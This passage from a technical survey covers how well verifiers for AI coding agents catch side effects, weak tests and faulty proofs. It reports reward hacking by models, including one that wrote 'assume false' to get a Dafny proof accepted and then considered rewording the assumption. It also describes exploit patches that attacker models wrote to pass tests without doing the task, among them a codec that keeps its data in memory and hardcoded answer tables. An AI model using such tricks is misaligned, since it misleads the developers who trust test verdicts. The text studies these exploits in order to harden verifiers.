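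A snapshot comparison attributes every change between the snapshots to the program. If another user edits the same database during the run, the program may fail because of that user's change. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains that final-state checks work only if the benchmark controls the starting point and every way the state can change.

The method misses changes to any state that its designers left out. Pysklo and colleagues exclude notifications, analytics and caches because the agent can't see them and the researchers consider them irrelevant to the evaluation, but a person who receives a notification can see it. The method also misses any change that the agent reverses before the second snapshot. If an agent makes a private folder public for a minute and then restores the setting, the snapshots match even if a stranger copied the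 files in between. Detecting this requires a log of the agent's actions.

### Which changes to allow

Most of the procedure is mechanical. The hard part is writing the list of allowed changes, especially when a task has several valid solutions.

The simplest approach is to store one correct final state. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's system for testing agents on business tasks, compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the expected one. The agent can look at a support ticket first, skip an unnecessary lookup or repeat a failed read, but any difference in the final state leads to rejection. One task asks for a hotel room "away from elevators and ice machines", and the expected record contains that wording. An agent that entered the same request in other words would fail unless the booking tool standardised the text. Conditions on individual fields, as in *Agent-Diff*, can accept a range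 of values, but somebody has to write them for every task.

A second approach takes the allowed changes from the reference solution. This makes every arbitrary choice in the solution a requirement, as discussed in the previous section. Allowing any change made by at least one of several trusted solutions is less strict, but can be too lenient. If one solution notifies a customer by email and another by text message, a verifier that allows both changes also accepts a program that sends both. The verifier therefore has to keep each solution's changes as a separate set and accept a run only if it matches one whole set.

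*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests EffectMatch, a system that compares an agent's changes with an approved outcome and blocks them if they don't match. For 15 of its tasks, the approved outcome came from the request, the initial state and the business rules before any agent ran, so nobody could fit it to what an agent did. This approach suits tasks with explicit rules, such as refunds, better than software projects, which leave many of their rules unwritten.

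Ordinary programs also make many harmless changes. Python saves compiled copies of modules, servers write logs, and a function may store earlier results to save time. A verifier that rejected all of these changes would reject most good software. But each exception leaves some state unchecked, so exceptions should be as narrow as possible. For example, a verifier should ignore a single timestamp rather than the whole table that contains it.

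Developers could instead tell the model what it mustn't touch. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Jonathan Gabor considers this for a coding task where the problem was writing files outside the repository. He objects that if the instructions point out every side effect and edge case, the task only measures how well an agent follows instructions, while a useful replacement for a developer would have to work out such details alone. This is a good objection, but it applies less to a general rule such as "Change nothing outside the project directory unless the task requires it", which can be used for many tasks without revealing what makes any of them difficult.

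### Duplicate writes in AppWorld

Abrich's audit provides the most direct evidence on whether existing verifiers enforce the frame condition. He examined two benchmarks that developers also use for reinforcement learning. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, and tests check the changes in the apps' databases. In WorkArena, agents use ServiceNow, an office administration platform, through a browser, and a verifier checks the records they create.

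Abrich edited the actions in the benchmarks' reference solutions by hand. Some edits left out work or entered a wrong value, while others completed the task but added something nobody had asked for. His software carried out each edited run using the benchmark's normal actions, and a separate check usually read the stored data before the official verifier returned its verdict. A pass counted as a false positive only if independent evidence showed the wrong effect.

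For AppWorld, the unrequested change was always a repeat of the last write (the last action that changed stored data). Abrich tried this on 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. The tests rejected 9 runs and passed 39. In 33 of the 39, the repeat caused no additional write, as when an agent likes a song it has already liked, and Abrich left these unconfirmed. The other 6 were false positives, covering all three variants of each of two templates.

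One of these templates asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. The edited run sends the last one again, so one person gets two requests for the same meal. AppWorld's tests do enforce part of the frame condition, since they check which tables changed and whether any existing request changed or disappeared. But they put the new requests in a dictionary with one entry per receiver:

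```python
requests = [("Ann", 20), ("Ben", 25), ("Cat", 30), ("Cat", 30)]
dict(requests)   # {"Ann": 20, "Ben": 25, "Cat": 30}
```

The second request to Cat overwrites the first, so the result looks the same as for three requests. The other template involves songs in a queue. Its tests compare sets, which also ignore repeats. In three more templates, the repeat changed the data and the tests caught it.

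Abrich repaired the tests by adding one assertion per template. The first requires exactly one new request for each coworker who owes money, and the second requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all 6 duplicates and passed all 6 correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors already recommends counts like these.

He also ran the repaired tests on 17 archived runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra to check whether the tests would reject good work. The original tests had passed 13 of these runs, and the new assertions rejected none of the 13. This is fairly weak evidence, because 12 of the 13 made the same change as the reference solution. The thirteenth also started playing music, which nobody had requested, and both versions of the tests accepted it. A count of songs can't detect that, but Agent-Diff's closed-world rule would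 if the snapshot included the music player.

### Extra fields in WorkArena

WorkArena has a check specifically for unrequested changes. Its form verifier compares the requested fields with the saved record, while a script in the web page monitors the other fields and sets a flag if one changes. But the script stores the flag in the page, and submitting the form loads a new page.

Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs, each with one correct run and one that also filled an unrequested field. In the 36 pairs that were complete and valid, he called the verifier once after submission, and it passed both runs every time. The remaining 48 pairs count as neither passes nor rejections. In 27, WorkArena had generated new serial numbers that invalidated the comparison. In the other 21, the extra field was hidden, read-only or disabled.

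BrowserGym, the framework that runs WorkArena, calls the verifier after every step. This makes no difference if an agent fills the extra field and submits the form in one step, but if the agent takes one action per step, the order of its actions matters. Abrich found this when he tested 12 fields with a check after each entry.

| Extra field | When filled | Runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | 0 |
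| Drop-down menu | Last | 4 | 0 |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | 1 |

The likely cause is that a browser reports a new choice in a drop-down menu at once but reports a change to a text field only when the user leaves the field. If the user edits the text field last, the browser reports the change when they click the submit button, and the new page then erases the flag. A repaired verifier that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

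The benchmark's makers clearly objected to an extra field in a form, though some people might not mind one. A comment in the script gives the script's purpose as ensuring "that only the expected fields are changed".

### How far the audit reaches

The two verifiers rejected 252 of the 261 runs with planted omissions or wrong values, and none of the other 9 was a confirmed false positive. In those 9, the omitted field already had the requested value by default, so the saved record was correct. The verifiers therefore seem much better at checking requested work than at noticing side effects. But Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, and he acknowledges that the contrast partly reflects where he looked.

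For the same reason, his counts don't estimate how common such loopholes are. Variants of one template nearly always receive the same verdict, so the 6 AppWorld failures amount to two faulty test designs. The 36 WorkArena pairs cover 12 fields in two kinds of form. The only side effect he tested in AppWorld was repeated writes. Both benchmarks also concern the use of applications, so his results may be a poor guide to side effects in ordinary generated programs.

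A preprint by Sun (2026), which Abrich summarises, found a similar pattern by a different method. Sun altered snapshots of valid final states from three benchmarks and reran the official evaluators on them. The evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the task in the ToolSandbox benchmark. No alteration of that kind was applicable in Sun's AppWorld sample, so Sun's results don't conflict with Abrich's duplicates. Altering snapshots takes less work than rerunning agents, but an altered snapshot might be a state that no sequence of actions can produce, whereas Abrich's edited runs reached their final states through normal actions.

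### Why rewards and scores miss side effects

Abrich lists three methods with reported training on 90 AppWorld tasks: CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit. The released training set also has 90 tasks, including the three payment tasks. CANOPY gives a reward of 1 if every test passes. Entropy-Preserving RL uses the share of tests that pass, and ProCredit adds credit for progress on tests that failed at the start. All three calculate the reward from test verdicts alone. The run with a duplicate request passes the same four tests as the correct run, so each method gives both runs the same reward.

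The duplicate and the clean run get equal rewards, so GRPO reinforces them equally, and the reward doesn't steer the model toward or away from the duplicate.

Training can still make duplicates more common if they result from behavior that earns reward. Suppose an app sometimes times out before saving a request and sometimes just after. An agent that always retries will complete more tasks than one that gives up, so training reinforces retrying, even though this creates a duplicate whenever the first request was saved. An agent could avoid this by first checking whether the request already exists, but checking wouldn't earn it any more reward.

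Agents do repeat these calls without anyone planting the error. Of the 249 runs in AppWorld's released baseline data that created a payment request, 29 made the same call twice, and 6 of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed. In 9 of them, a failed test required exactly one new request, and the other 20 failed only on other checks. None of the 89 passing runs repeated the call, so no duplicate earned an undeserved pass. But these runs come from different tasks than the ones with the loophole. Abrich trained no model. He suggests training one policy on the original tests and another on the repaired ones, then counting the duplicates.

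Comparing scores doesn't reveal side effects either. Some audits add a suspected exploit to a run and look for a change in its score, but here the duplicate changes only the stored data, not the score. Two agents that each complete 80% of tasks also get the same leaderboard score, even if one leaves many duplicates. Protecting the verifier from tampering doesn't help, because creating the duplicate doesn't alter the verifier.

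A language model could read the record of each run and look for unwanted changes, but it might miss many of them. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a benchmark for such judges. It includes 232 runs with bad side effects, and the judge that did best on them identified the type of mistake in only 24.1%.

A verifier that detects side effects still needs a rule for how they change the reward. If any stray change means a reward of zero, as in Agent-Diff's scoring, a group in which every run makes a small stray change gives GRPO no learning signal. Abrich mentions using a penalty instead, which would still give cleaner runs a higher reward. The penalty must be large enough, though, or a harmful shortcut that completes more tasks may gain more reward than the penalty removes.

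### Hidden state in ordinary code

Rajan found a programming example in DeepSWE, when he asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that pass a task's tests without solving the task. The task was to write a codec, a pair of functions that convert data into a form suitable for storage and back again. The patch kept the original data in a table in the process's memory. A simplified version looks like this:

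```python
_table = []

def encode(data):
    _table.append(data)
    return len(_table) - 1

def decode(code):
    return _table[code]
```

The patch decodes every value correctly in the process that encoded it, so even a million random inputs wouldn't expose the fault. But if a user saves an encoded value to disk and restarts the program, the table is empty and the data are lost. A codec's output should be decodable in other processes too.

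A better check than comparing snapshots is to encode in one process and decode in another. This codec fails that check because its answer depends on the table, whereas a program with an ordinary cache still gives the right answer, only more slowly. Snapshots would show only that the table grew, which also happens with any legitimate cache. The patch shows that the trick can pass DeepSWE's tests, but it isn't evidence that models learn it in training, because Rajan's prompt asked for an exploit.

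GPU kernels, the programs that run on graphics processors, have another kind of hidden state in the memory their threads share. KernelBench, a benchmark for generated kernels, runs each kernel on five random inputs and accepts it if its outputs are close enough to those of a reference. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted small faults in correct kernels to see how many this check would miss. They counted a fault only if they could show a valid input on which the faulty kernel fails. The check missed 16.9% of the 7,384 faults they counted.

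| Kind of fault | Faults with a witness | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic (such as the wrong rule for ties) | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% |

Most of the missed faults concern output values and have little to do with state. In one problem, the kernel must produce 393,216 outputs that sum to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. The check allows errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Better inputs catch many of the other faults. With two well-chosen inputs per problem, Du and colleagues detected 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults they hadn't used to choose the inputs.

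The synchronisation faults do involve state. Threads exchange partial results through shared memory, and a barrier in the code makes them wait until all of them have written. Without the barrier, a thread that reads too early may get an old value and make the output wrong. This rarely happens with small, evenly divided workloads. Synchronisation faults make up about 9% of the faults the check missed.

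Some boundary faults break the frame condition directly. One kind removes the guard that stops surplus threads from writing past the end of the output. If the stray write lands in unused memory, every output is still correct, so comparing outputs cannot detect the fault. Such a fault has no witness, so Du and colleagues left it out of the 16.9%, along with altered kernels that behave the same as the original. Detecting it requires a memory checker, which monitors the addresses a kernel reads and writes while it runs.

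## Machine-checked proofs as the reward

A proof can cover every permitted input, whereas the verifiers described so far run a program on a limited number of them. Someone first writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. A proof checker then accepts the program only if it can establish that the program meets the specification. The checker may reject a correct program if its proof is incomplete.

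### Specifying the duplicate-removal task

Here is a specification of `dedupe` in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker:

```dafny
method Dedupe(a: array<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  // same values as the input
  ensures forall x :: x in r <==> x in a[..]
  // no value twice
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
  // in order of first occurrence
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==>
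    exists p :: 0 <= p < a.Length && a[p] == r[i] && r[j] !in a[..p+1]
  // input unchanged
  ensures a[..] == old(a[..])
```

Each `ensures` line is a postcondition. A precondition, written `requires`, limits the inputs. This task has none, because any list is allowed. If a precondition required the list to be sorted already, Program A would be correct, since its only fault is that it sorts the output.

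The last clause protects the input and rules out Program B, which overwrites the caller's list. It also keeps the other clauses meaningful, because `a[..]` in a postcondition means the array as it is when the method ends. Without this clause, a program with permission to write to the array could fill it with zeros, return [0] and satisfy the other three. (Dafny forbids such writes unless the specification contains `modifies a`, but many languages have no such rule.)

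A correct program can go through the array and append each value that isn't yet in the result. To prove the program correct for arrays of any length, the checker needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. Here, the invariant is that after the loop has processed i elements, the result contains the distinct values among them in order of first occurrence. When i reaches the end of the array, the invariant implies the first three postconditions. A termination measure shows that the loop ends. The number of remaining elements works because it falls by one each round and can't go below zero.

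Dafny splits the proof into small logical claims (proof obligations) and passes them to an automatic solver, which often can't prove them without extra annotations. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a correct program that checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Dafny rejected it three times while a language model worked on the annotations. The last missing annotation stated that the first i elements are the whole array once i equals its length. Proof checkers therefore produce many false negatives, while false positives come mostly from faults in the specification or loopholes in the checking.

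### Training against a proof checker

Ma, Zhang and colleagues used this kind of checking as the reward for Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. One of their two training sets, DafnyBench, contains Dafny programs written by people. The other comes from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to write specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each specification comes with a simplified Python program that captures the behaviour of the fix, and Nagini, a proof checker for Python, verifies the program against the specification.

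The models learned two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program and writes the missing invariants and other hints for the checker. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the proof. It has 20 turns to run the checker, read the error messages, run the program and submit.

A reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else gives GRPO no signal when every attempt fails. The researchers therefore give partial credit. They sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. If a task has N_c obligations in category c and e_c of them fail, the partial credit is

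$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,r_c}{\sum_c w_c},\qquad r_c=\frac{\max(0,\,N_c-e_c)}{N_c}$$

where the sums skip categories the task doesn't use. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and the other two 0.25. If a task has four postconditions and two safety obligations, and one postcondition fails, Ω is (0.75 + 0.5)/1.5, or 0.83.

An audit then checks that the specification is unchanged and that the program doesn't tell the checker to assume something it should prove. The full score is

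$$s=\Omega-[\text{specification altered}]-3\,[\text{proof assumed}]+2\,[\text{checker and audit accept}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A complete proof scores at least 2 and an honest partial one between 0 and 1. Never submitting anything scores −1.5, which is still better than assuming the proof.

The audit was necessary. One model submitted an essentially empty program, which Dafny accepted because it contained nothing to prove. Another task required a square number strictly between x and y whenever y exceeds x by more than 2, which is impossible when x is 4 and y is 8. The model identified this problem and wrote `assume false`, from which any conclusion follows. Dafny reported success, but the audit reduced the score to −3. The model's next turn included reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

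Before training, between 10% and 45% of DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the rate fell to nearly zero. However, the audit finds forbidden assumptions by searching for known constructs on a list, so it could miss a trick that isn't listed.

The partial credit can also score a wrong program above a correct one, as happened in one of the published episodes. The task was to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model's first program used a method that works only on sorted arrays, and its invariants were false, but it received the full partial credit of 1. Its final program was correct but lacked invariants, and received 0.67. The likely reason is that Dafny assumes an invariant after the loop even if it couldn't prove it, so a false invariant can make the postconditions provable. The failed invariant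 doesn't lower the score, because in code generation the score counts only obligations that come from the specification. A complete proof still scores higher than either program, but in a group without one, GRPO may reinforce false invariants.

### What the training achieved

The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that the largest model solved under different training signals.

| Training signal | Annotation repair | Code generation |
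|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made a large difference in code generation, but in annotation repair it beat the simple reward by only two tasks out of 129. The simple reward is a relevant comparison because Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe earlier systems that train on Dafny's feedback, including *Re:Form* (2025) and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), as rewarding the checker's verdict.

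Some of the gain in code generation came from a second model, trained on annotation repair and then frozen. It rewrote the annotations of every submission, and the better of the two versions counted. Without the second model, the result was 88.7%. Training also raised the rate from 17.2% to 36.6% on Verus, a checker for the language Rust that wasn't used in training. All these results are for the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

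On SWE-Proof, code generation rose from 56.3% to 100%, but the perfect score may come from only 32 tasks. The paper reports 109 held-out tasks, yet no whole number of tasks out of 109 gives 56.3%, while all of this model's rates on the two SWE-Proof task types fit a set of 32. Solving 32 out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate of about 91%. In a harder follow-up whose figures do fit 109 tasks, the trained model initially verified 76.1%.

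That follow-up also required a patch to the real repository, because the proof covers only the simplified program. The reward for the patch came from the tests that normally decide whether an issue is resolved. With the frozen helper, the share of resolved issues rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without it, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear trend during training. Both runs rewarded passing the tests directly, so the results don't tell us how much the proofs contributed.

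### When the specification is wrong

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. The impossible task about square numbers shows how a specification can become vacuous, meaning a program can satisfy it without doing anything useful. Another method in the same file calls the impossible one with 4 and 8, and its postcondition is that 1 equals 2. Dafny verifies this postcondition if it assumes the impossible specification holds, because anything follows from a contradiction.

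A weak specification is satisfiable but accepts incorrect programs, as the one for `dedupe` would without its clause about order. A specification can also state the wrong property, for instance because a symbol has an unexpected meaning. In Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, 2 − 3 and 2/0 both equal 0 for natural numbers.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such faults in five Lean benchmarks of mathematical theorems. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of these benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a division where the check couldn't confirm that the divisor isn't zero. For 398 findings, the tools proved the fault mechanically, for example with a counterexample. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, apparently because many of its files contain axioms, which Lean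 accepts without proof and a model could simply cite. Neither total is an error rate, since many of the versions overlap and one problem can produce several findings.

The researchers also repaired 20 problems with proven faults. Two proof-writing models had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable, but one solved 3 of the repaired versions and the other solved 2. An unprovable statement gives no useful training signal, but a model can earn the reward for a vacuous statement by finding the contradiction in its assumptions. These benchmarks contain mathematics rather than programs, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such faults are in software specifications.

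Even with a sound specification, the system that runs the checker can accept an invalid proof. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one command report success when no proof had passed the normal check. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. The researchers recommend running a patched version and listing the axioms that each accepted proof depends on.

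### Specifications written by a model

Since most tasks don't come with a formal specification, a language model might write one. Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, giving it the issue and the repository but not the fix. Three model reviewers judged each specification, and on average 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of the behaviour the issue required. Only 3.9% were too weak for the functions they did cover. The model usually described functions precisely but often left out others that also had to change.

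| What the model had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% |
| A specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| A correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three proof checkers. A correct specification helps partly by showing the model which functions to change, but it still added 6.9 points on average over runs in which the model received only that information.

Training makes the problem more serious if the reward depends on a specification that the model writes. In *Re:Form*, the model writes specifications for existing code, and one of the rewards is for specifications that Dafny verifies against the code. On its own, that reward would also be given for the postcondition `true`, which every program satisfies. Ma, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the specification before training, but then somebody else has to make sure it is correct.

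### Testing a specification

Before using a specification as a reward, developers can test whether it accepts programs known to be correct and rejects programs known to be wrong. For every SWE-Proof task, the reference implementation must pass verification and the code from before the fix must fail. Most copies of the reference implementation with one operator changed must also fail. Language models then try to write correct programs that the specification rejects and wrong programs that it accepts.

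A failed proof in these tests is weak evidence that a program violates the specification, because the checker also rejects correct programs that lack an invariant the proof needs. It's better to show the violation directly. For Program A, it's enough to run it on [2, 1, 2] and check that the result, [1, 2], breaks the clause about order.

If a task allows only one output for each input, the specification should too. To check this, a developer can try to prove that any two outputs satisfying the specification for the same input are equal. The proof succeeds for `dedupe`, but it fails without the clause about order, because [2, 1] and [1, 2] are then both valid results for [2, 1, 2]. When a task has several right answers, the proof should fail, and the developer can check that the different outputs are all acceptable.

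None of these tests can prove that a specification matches the intent, as Ma, Mikek and colleagues acknowledge. Their system also saw the reference fix and the official tests when it wrote each specification, so the specification could include an unstated requirement from either. The link between the proof and the real software still depends on testing. The proofs rely on assumptions about existing functions that the new code calls, which the researchers checked by running those functions on many inputs. The verified program is a simplified version of the real patch, and they compared it with the repository code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

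### Coverage and cost

Proofs are appealing because they cover every input within the specification. Ma, Mikek and colleagues had language models search for inputs on which an accepted patch behaves differently from the reference fix. The share of issues counted as solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the accepted patches differed on some input. PatchDiff's rate was similar, and in both cases some of the differences may be harmless.

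Writing specifications takes most of the effort. The median SWE-Proof specification has 117 lines, while the average fix in SWE-bench Verified changes or adds 14. On the larger tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the same method worked for 242 of 266 Python tasks, but it needed a known correct fix for each one. In 22 of the remaining 24, the fix renamed or moved code, or made other changes that preconditions and postconditions can't describe.

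Computation seems to be a smaller obstacle. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report that updating the model took just over half the time in each training step on DafnyBench, and generating text took about a third. Checking proofs took only part of the remaining time. Their main runs still took about a week on 32 GPUs.

Few software projects have formal specifications, so proofs are most practical as a reward where many attempts can be checked against one specification that is much easier to review than the programs. Sorting routines and data formats are good candidates. A repository issue usually needs its own specification, and if a model writes it, a person may need to review more lines than the fix contains.

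## Searching for wrong programs that a verifier accepts

Without a formal specification, developers rely on tests and need to know where those tests are weak. The audits in earlier sections mostly examined programs that models wrote while trying to solve the tasks. Training can produce very different programs because it reinforces whatever passes, including kinds of program that were too rare at the start to appear in a fixed sample.

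Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of wrong program once in 10,000 attempts, and the tests accept it. An audit of 100 programs would miss it 99% of the time. A training run with 200,000 attempts would produce it about 20 times even if the policy never changed. On tasks where nothing else passes, GRPO would reinforce it strongly, making it more common.

Auditors therefore look for such programs before training. They call this attacking the verifier, and they call a program that passes without doing the task an exploit.

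### What attackers exploit

Most exploits take advantage of a few kinds of flaw:

- The tests use a small set of fixed inputs, so a program can store the answers. Rajan found a patch that was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.
- The test data give the answer away. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, describe a disk-monitoring script that ignored the diagnostic data and went by names such as `healthy_ssd` and `failing_hdd`.
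- The verifier looks for text when the task asks for behaviour. In another of their examples, an agent passed by adding a required setting as a comment, which has no effect.
- The tests cover only part of the change. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mention a task to add a cache whose tests covered only the error cases, so functions that did nothing passed.
- The comparison is too loose, for example when a verifier accepts any answer that contains the right number somewhere.

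Other attacks interfere with the grading software itself, which is why developers increasingly run it in a separate environment that the agent can't change.

### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing means running software on many generated inputs to find faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) fuzzes verifiers with answers already known to be right or wrong. Ray wrote a loose and a strict verifier for each of three kinds of task: arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls (structured text that tells another program what to do). If the loose verifier accepts a wrong answer that the strict one rejects, the loose one probably lacks a check.

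The loose code verifier accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs on average, and the strict one accepted none. When Ray then added the checks one at a time, the loosest version accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value instead of just printing it reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. Adding checks one at a time is an easy way to find out which ones matter, but the zero means little because he designed both the faults and the checks.

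The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but not in the final-answer format that Ray required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the instruction. Another checker, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. It might have rejected correct calls too, but the set contained none. A search for false positives should therefore always include some correct programs.

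Ray also ran a simple learning algorithm that chose among prepared answer templates. With the loose arithmetic verifier as the reward, the algorithm reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its answers. Because the templates already included exploits and he trained no language model, the experiment shows that a reward can make known exploits more common, but not how quickly a policy would discover new ones.

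### Asking a model to cheat

Fuzzing with prepared faults finds only the kinds of faults that somebody thought of in advance. Rajan instead had language models invent wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model received the issue, the tests that the fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It had to write up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue.

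He ran the patches that the model was fairly confident about and checked those that passed against the reference fix, as in his audits of training data. He called a task hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. In one task, Django had to handle binary data of type `memoryview`, and an accepted patch replaced any such data with the word "memoryview". In another, an accepted patch for the astronomy library Astropy worked only for a property named `bar`, the name used in the test.

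| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Difference on a case the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the share of hackable tasks depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also grows with the number of attempts. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. With the excerpt, each run found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but the three runs together found 35, or 71%. A hackable-task rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker was used, what it was shown and how many attempts it made.

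Without the excerpt, 28 of the 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the reference fix itself, compared with 4% when the model could see what to avoid. The model labelled one of them "minimal true fix". When the correct fix is only a line or two, it may be the easiest way to pass the tests, although Rajan notes that the model could also have memorised some fixes.

An audit that counts every pass as an exploit therefore overstates the problem. The first version of his own paper, from June 2026, did this. It reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but 3 of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable had passed only with the reference fix. A paper that cites 28.6% is using that version.

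Even the corrected rates include some harmless differences, so the last column is useful as a stricter measure. A person read the passing patches only for Sonnet 4 and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

The row without the excerpt is closest to a policy's situation in training, because the policy normally sees neither the reference fix nor the tests. But even that rate doesn't directly predict what the policy will do, because the policy makes many attempts and receives a reward after each, whereas this attacker had no feedback.

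### Comparing the results with 134 submissions

If weak tests inflate scores, models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks. Rajan checked this on 134 public SWE-bench submissions. On the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack in its first run, their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. (The match with the old 28.6% rate is a coincidence.) The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions. Random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty produced a gap this large at most once in 2,000 draws.

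This is weaker support for the audit than it looks, because task difficulty could also explain it. An attacker can exploit a task only if it can write a patch that passes, which is probably easier on tasks that honest models also pass. Sonnet 5.5 got at least one patch through on 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones. Marking all 32 as "hackable", whether or not the patches were correct, gives a gap of 27.1 points. Random sets drawn from the passable tasks matched the original gap about 9% of the time.

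Combining the three attack runs gave somewhat better evidence. For tasks that were hackable in at least two runs, matched random sets showed a gap at least as large only 1.4% of the time. Weak tests may raise scores a little beyond what passability explains. But of the 39 tasks that were passable in at least one run, only 4 were not hackable in any run, so the comparison depends on very few tasks.

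A faulty audit also did better on this comparison than the corrected one. The original list of 14 tasks from Sonnet 4, including the three mistakes, had a gap of 14.1 points, and removing the mistakes reduced it to 7.6. Having 134 submissions doesn't help much either, because they all ran on the same 49 tasks.

### Attacks on newer benchmarks

Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack several benchmarks released in 2026. The model usually had two attempts per task, one with only what an ordinary agent sees and one with the tests also shown. Here he counted an attack that passed the benchmark's tests only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed, which is stricter than counting any difference in behaviour.

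The attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, even after a 404-hour repair of the benchmark. For example, one task required a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the accepted patch rejected only the two arguments in the tests. On another 35 tasks, an attack's patch passed but Rajan couldn't determine whether it was correct, so the true rate for this attacker could be between 23% and 58%.

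The repair had mostly dealt with other problems. The largest groups of faults Dan and colleagues list are defects in the grading setup and requirements missing from the instructions, both of which can make correct patches fail. In the last round of repairs, one audit compared instructions with tests without running anything, and the other studied failed attempts, which can't reveal that a test accepts wrong patches. The engineers wrote no new tests. Of the 34 tasks whose main fault was insufficient tests, they removed 33 and added one assertion to the other. Their final check confirmed that every task rejects an empty patch, which is about the weakest attack possible.

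DeepSWE had 9 hackable tasks out of 112, including the codec described earlier, which kept its data in memory. Terminal-Bench 4.1 had 2 out of 62, and both attacks worked only when the model had read the tests. These rates count tasks on which a wrong solution can pass. They don't measure how often models submit one when trying to solve the task.

### One model attacks, another repairs

Blocking one exploit often leaves others open. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three models, which could not see the verifiers, to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks. A language model reviewed the passing runs and classified 323 tasks (16%) as hackable. For one task, which was to set up a virtual display, the verifier accepted three different fakes.

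Published counts of hackable tasks from this audit differ. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists 331, and Zeng and colleagues report 409 of 1,860 (22%), yet all three papers describe 3,632 successful hacks. The groups may have counted tasks shared by several benchmarks differently.

To repair the verifiers, Zhong and colleagues used a loop with three roles:

1. A hacker model tries up to three times to pass without doing the task.
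2. A fixer model changes the verifier so that it rejects the exploit.
3. A solver model attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change.
4. The hacker attacks the current verifier, and the loop continues until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

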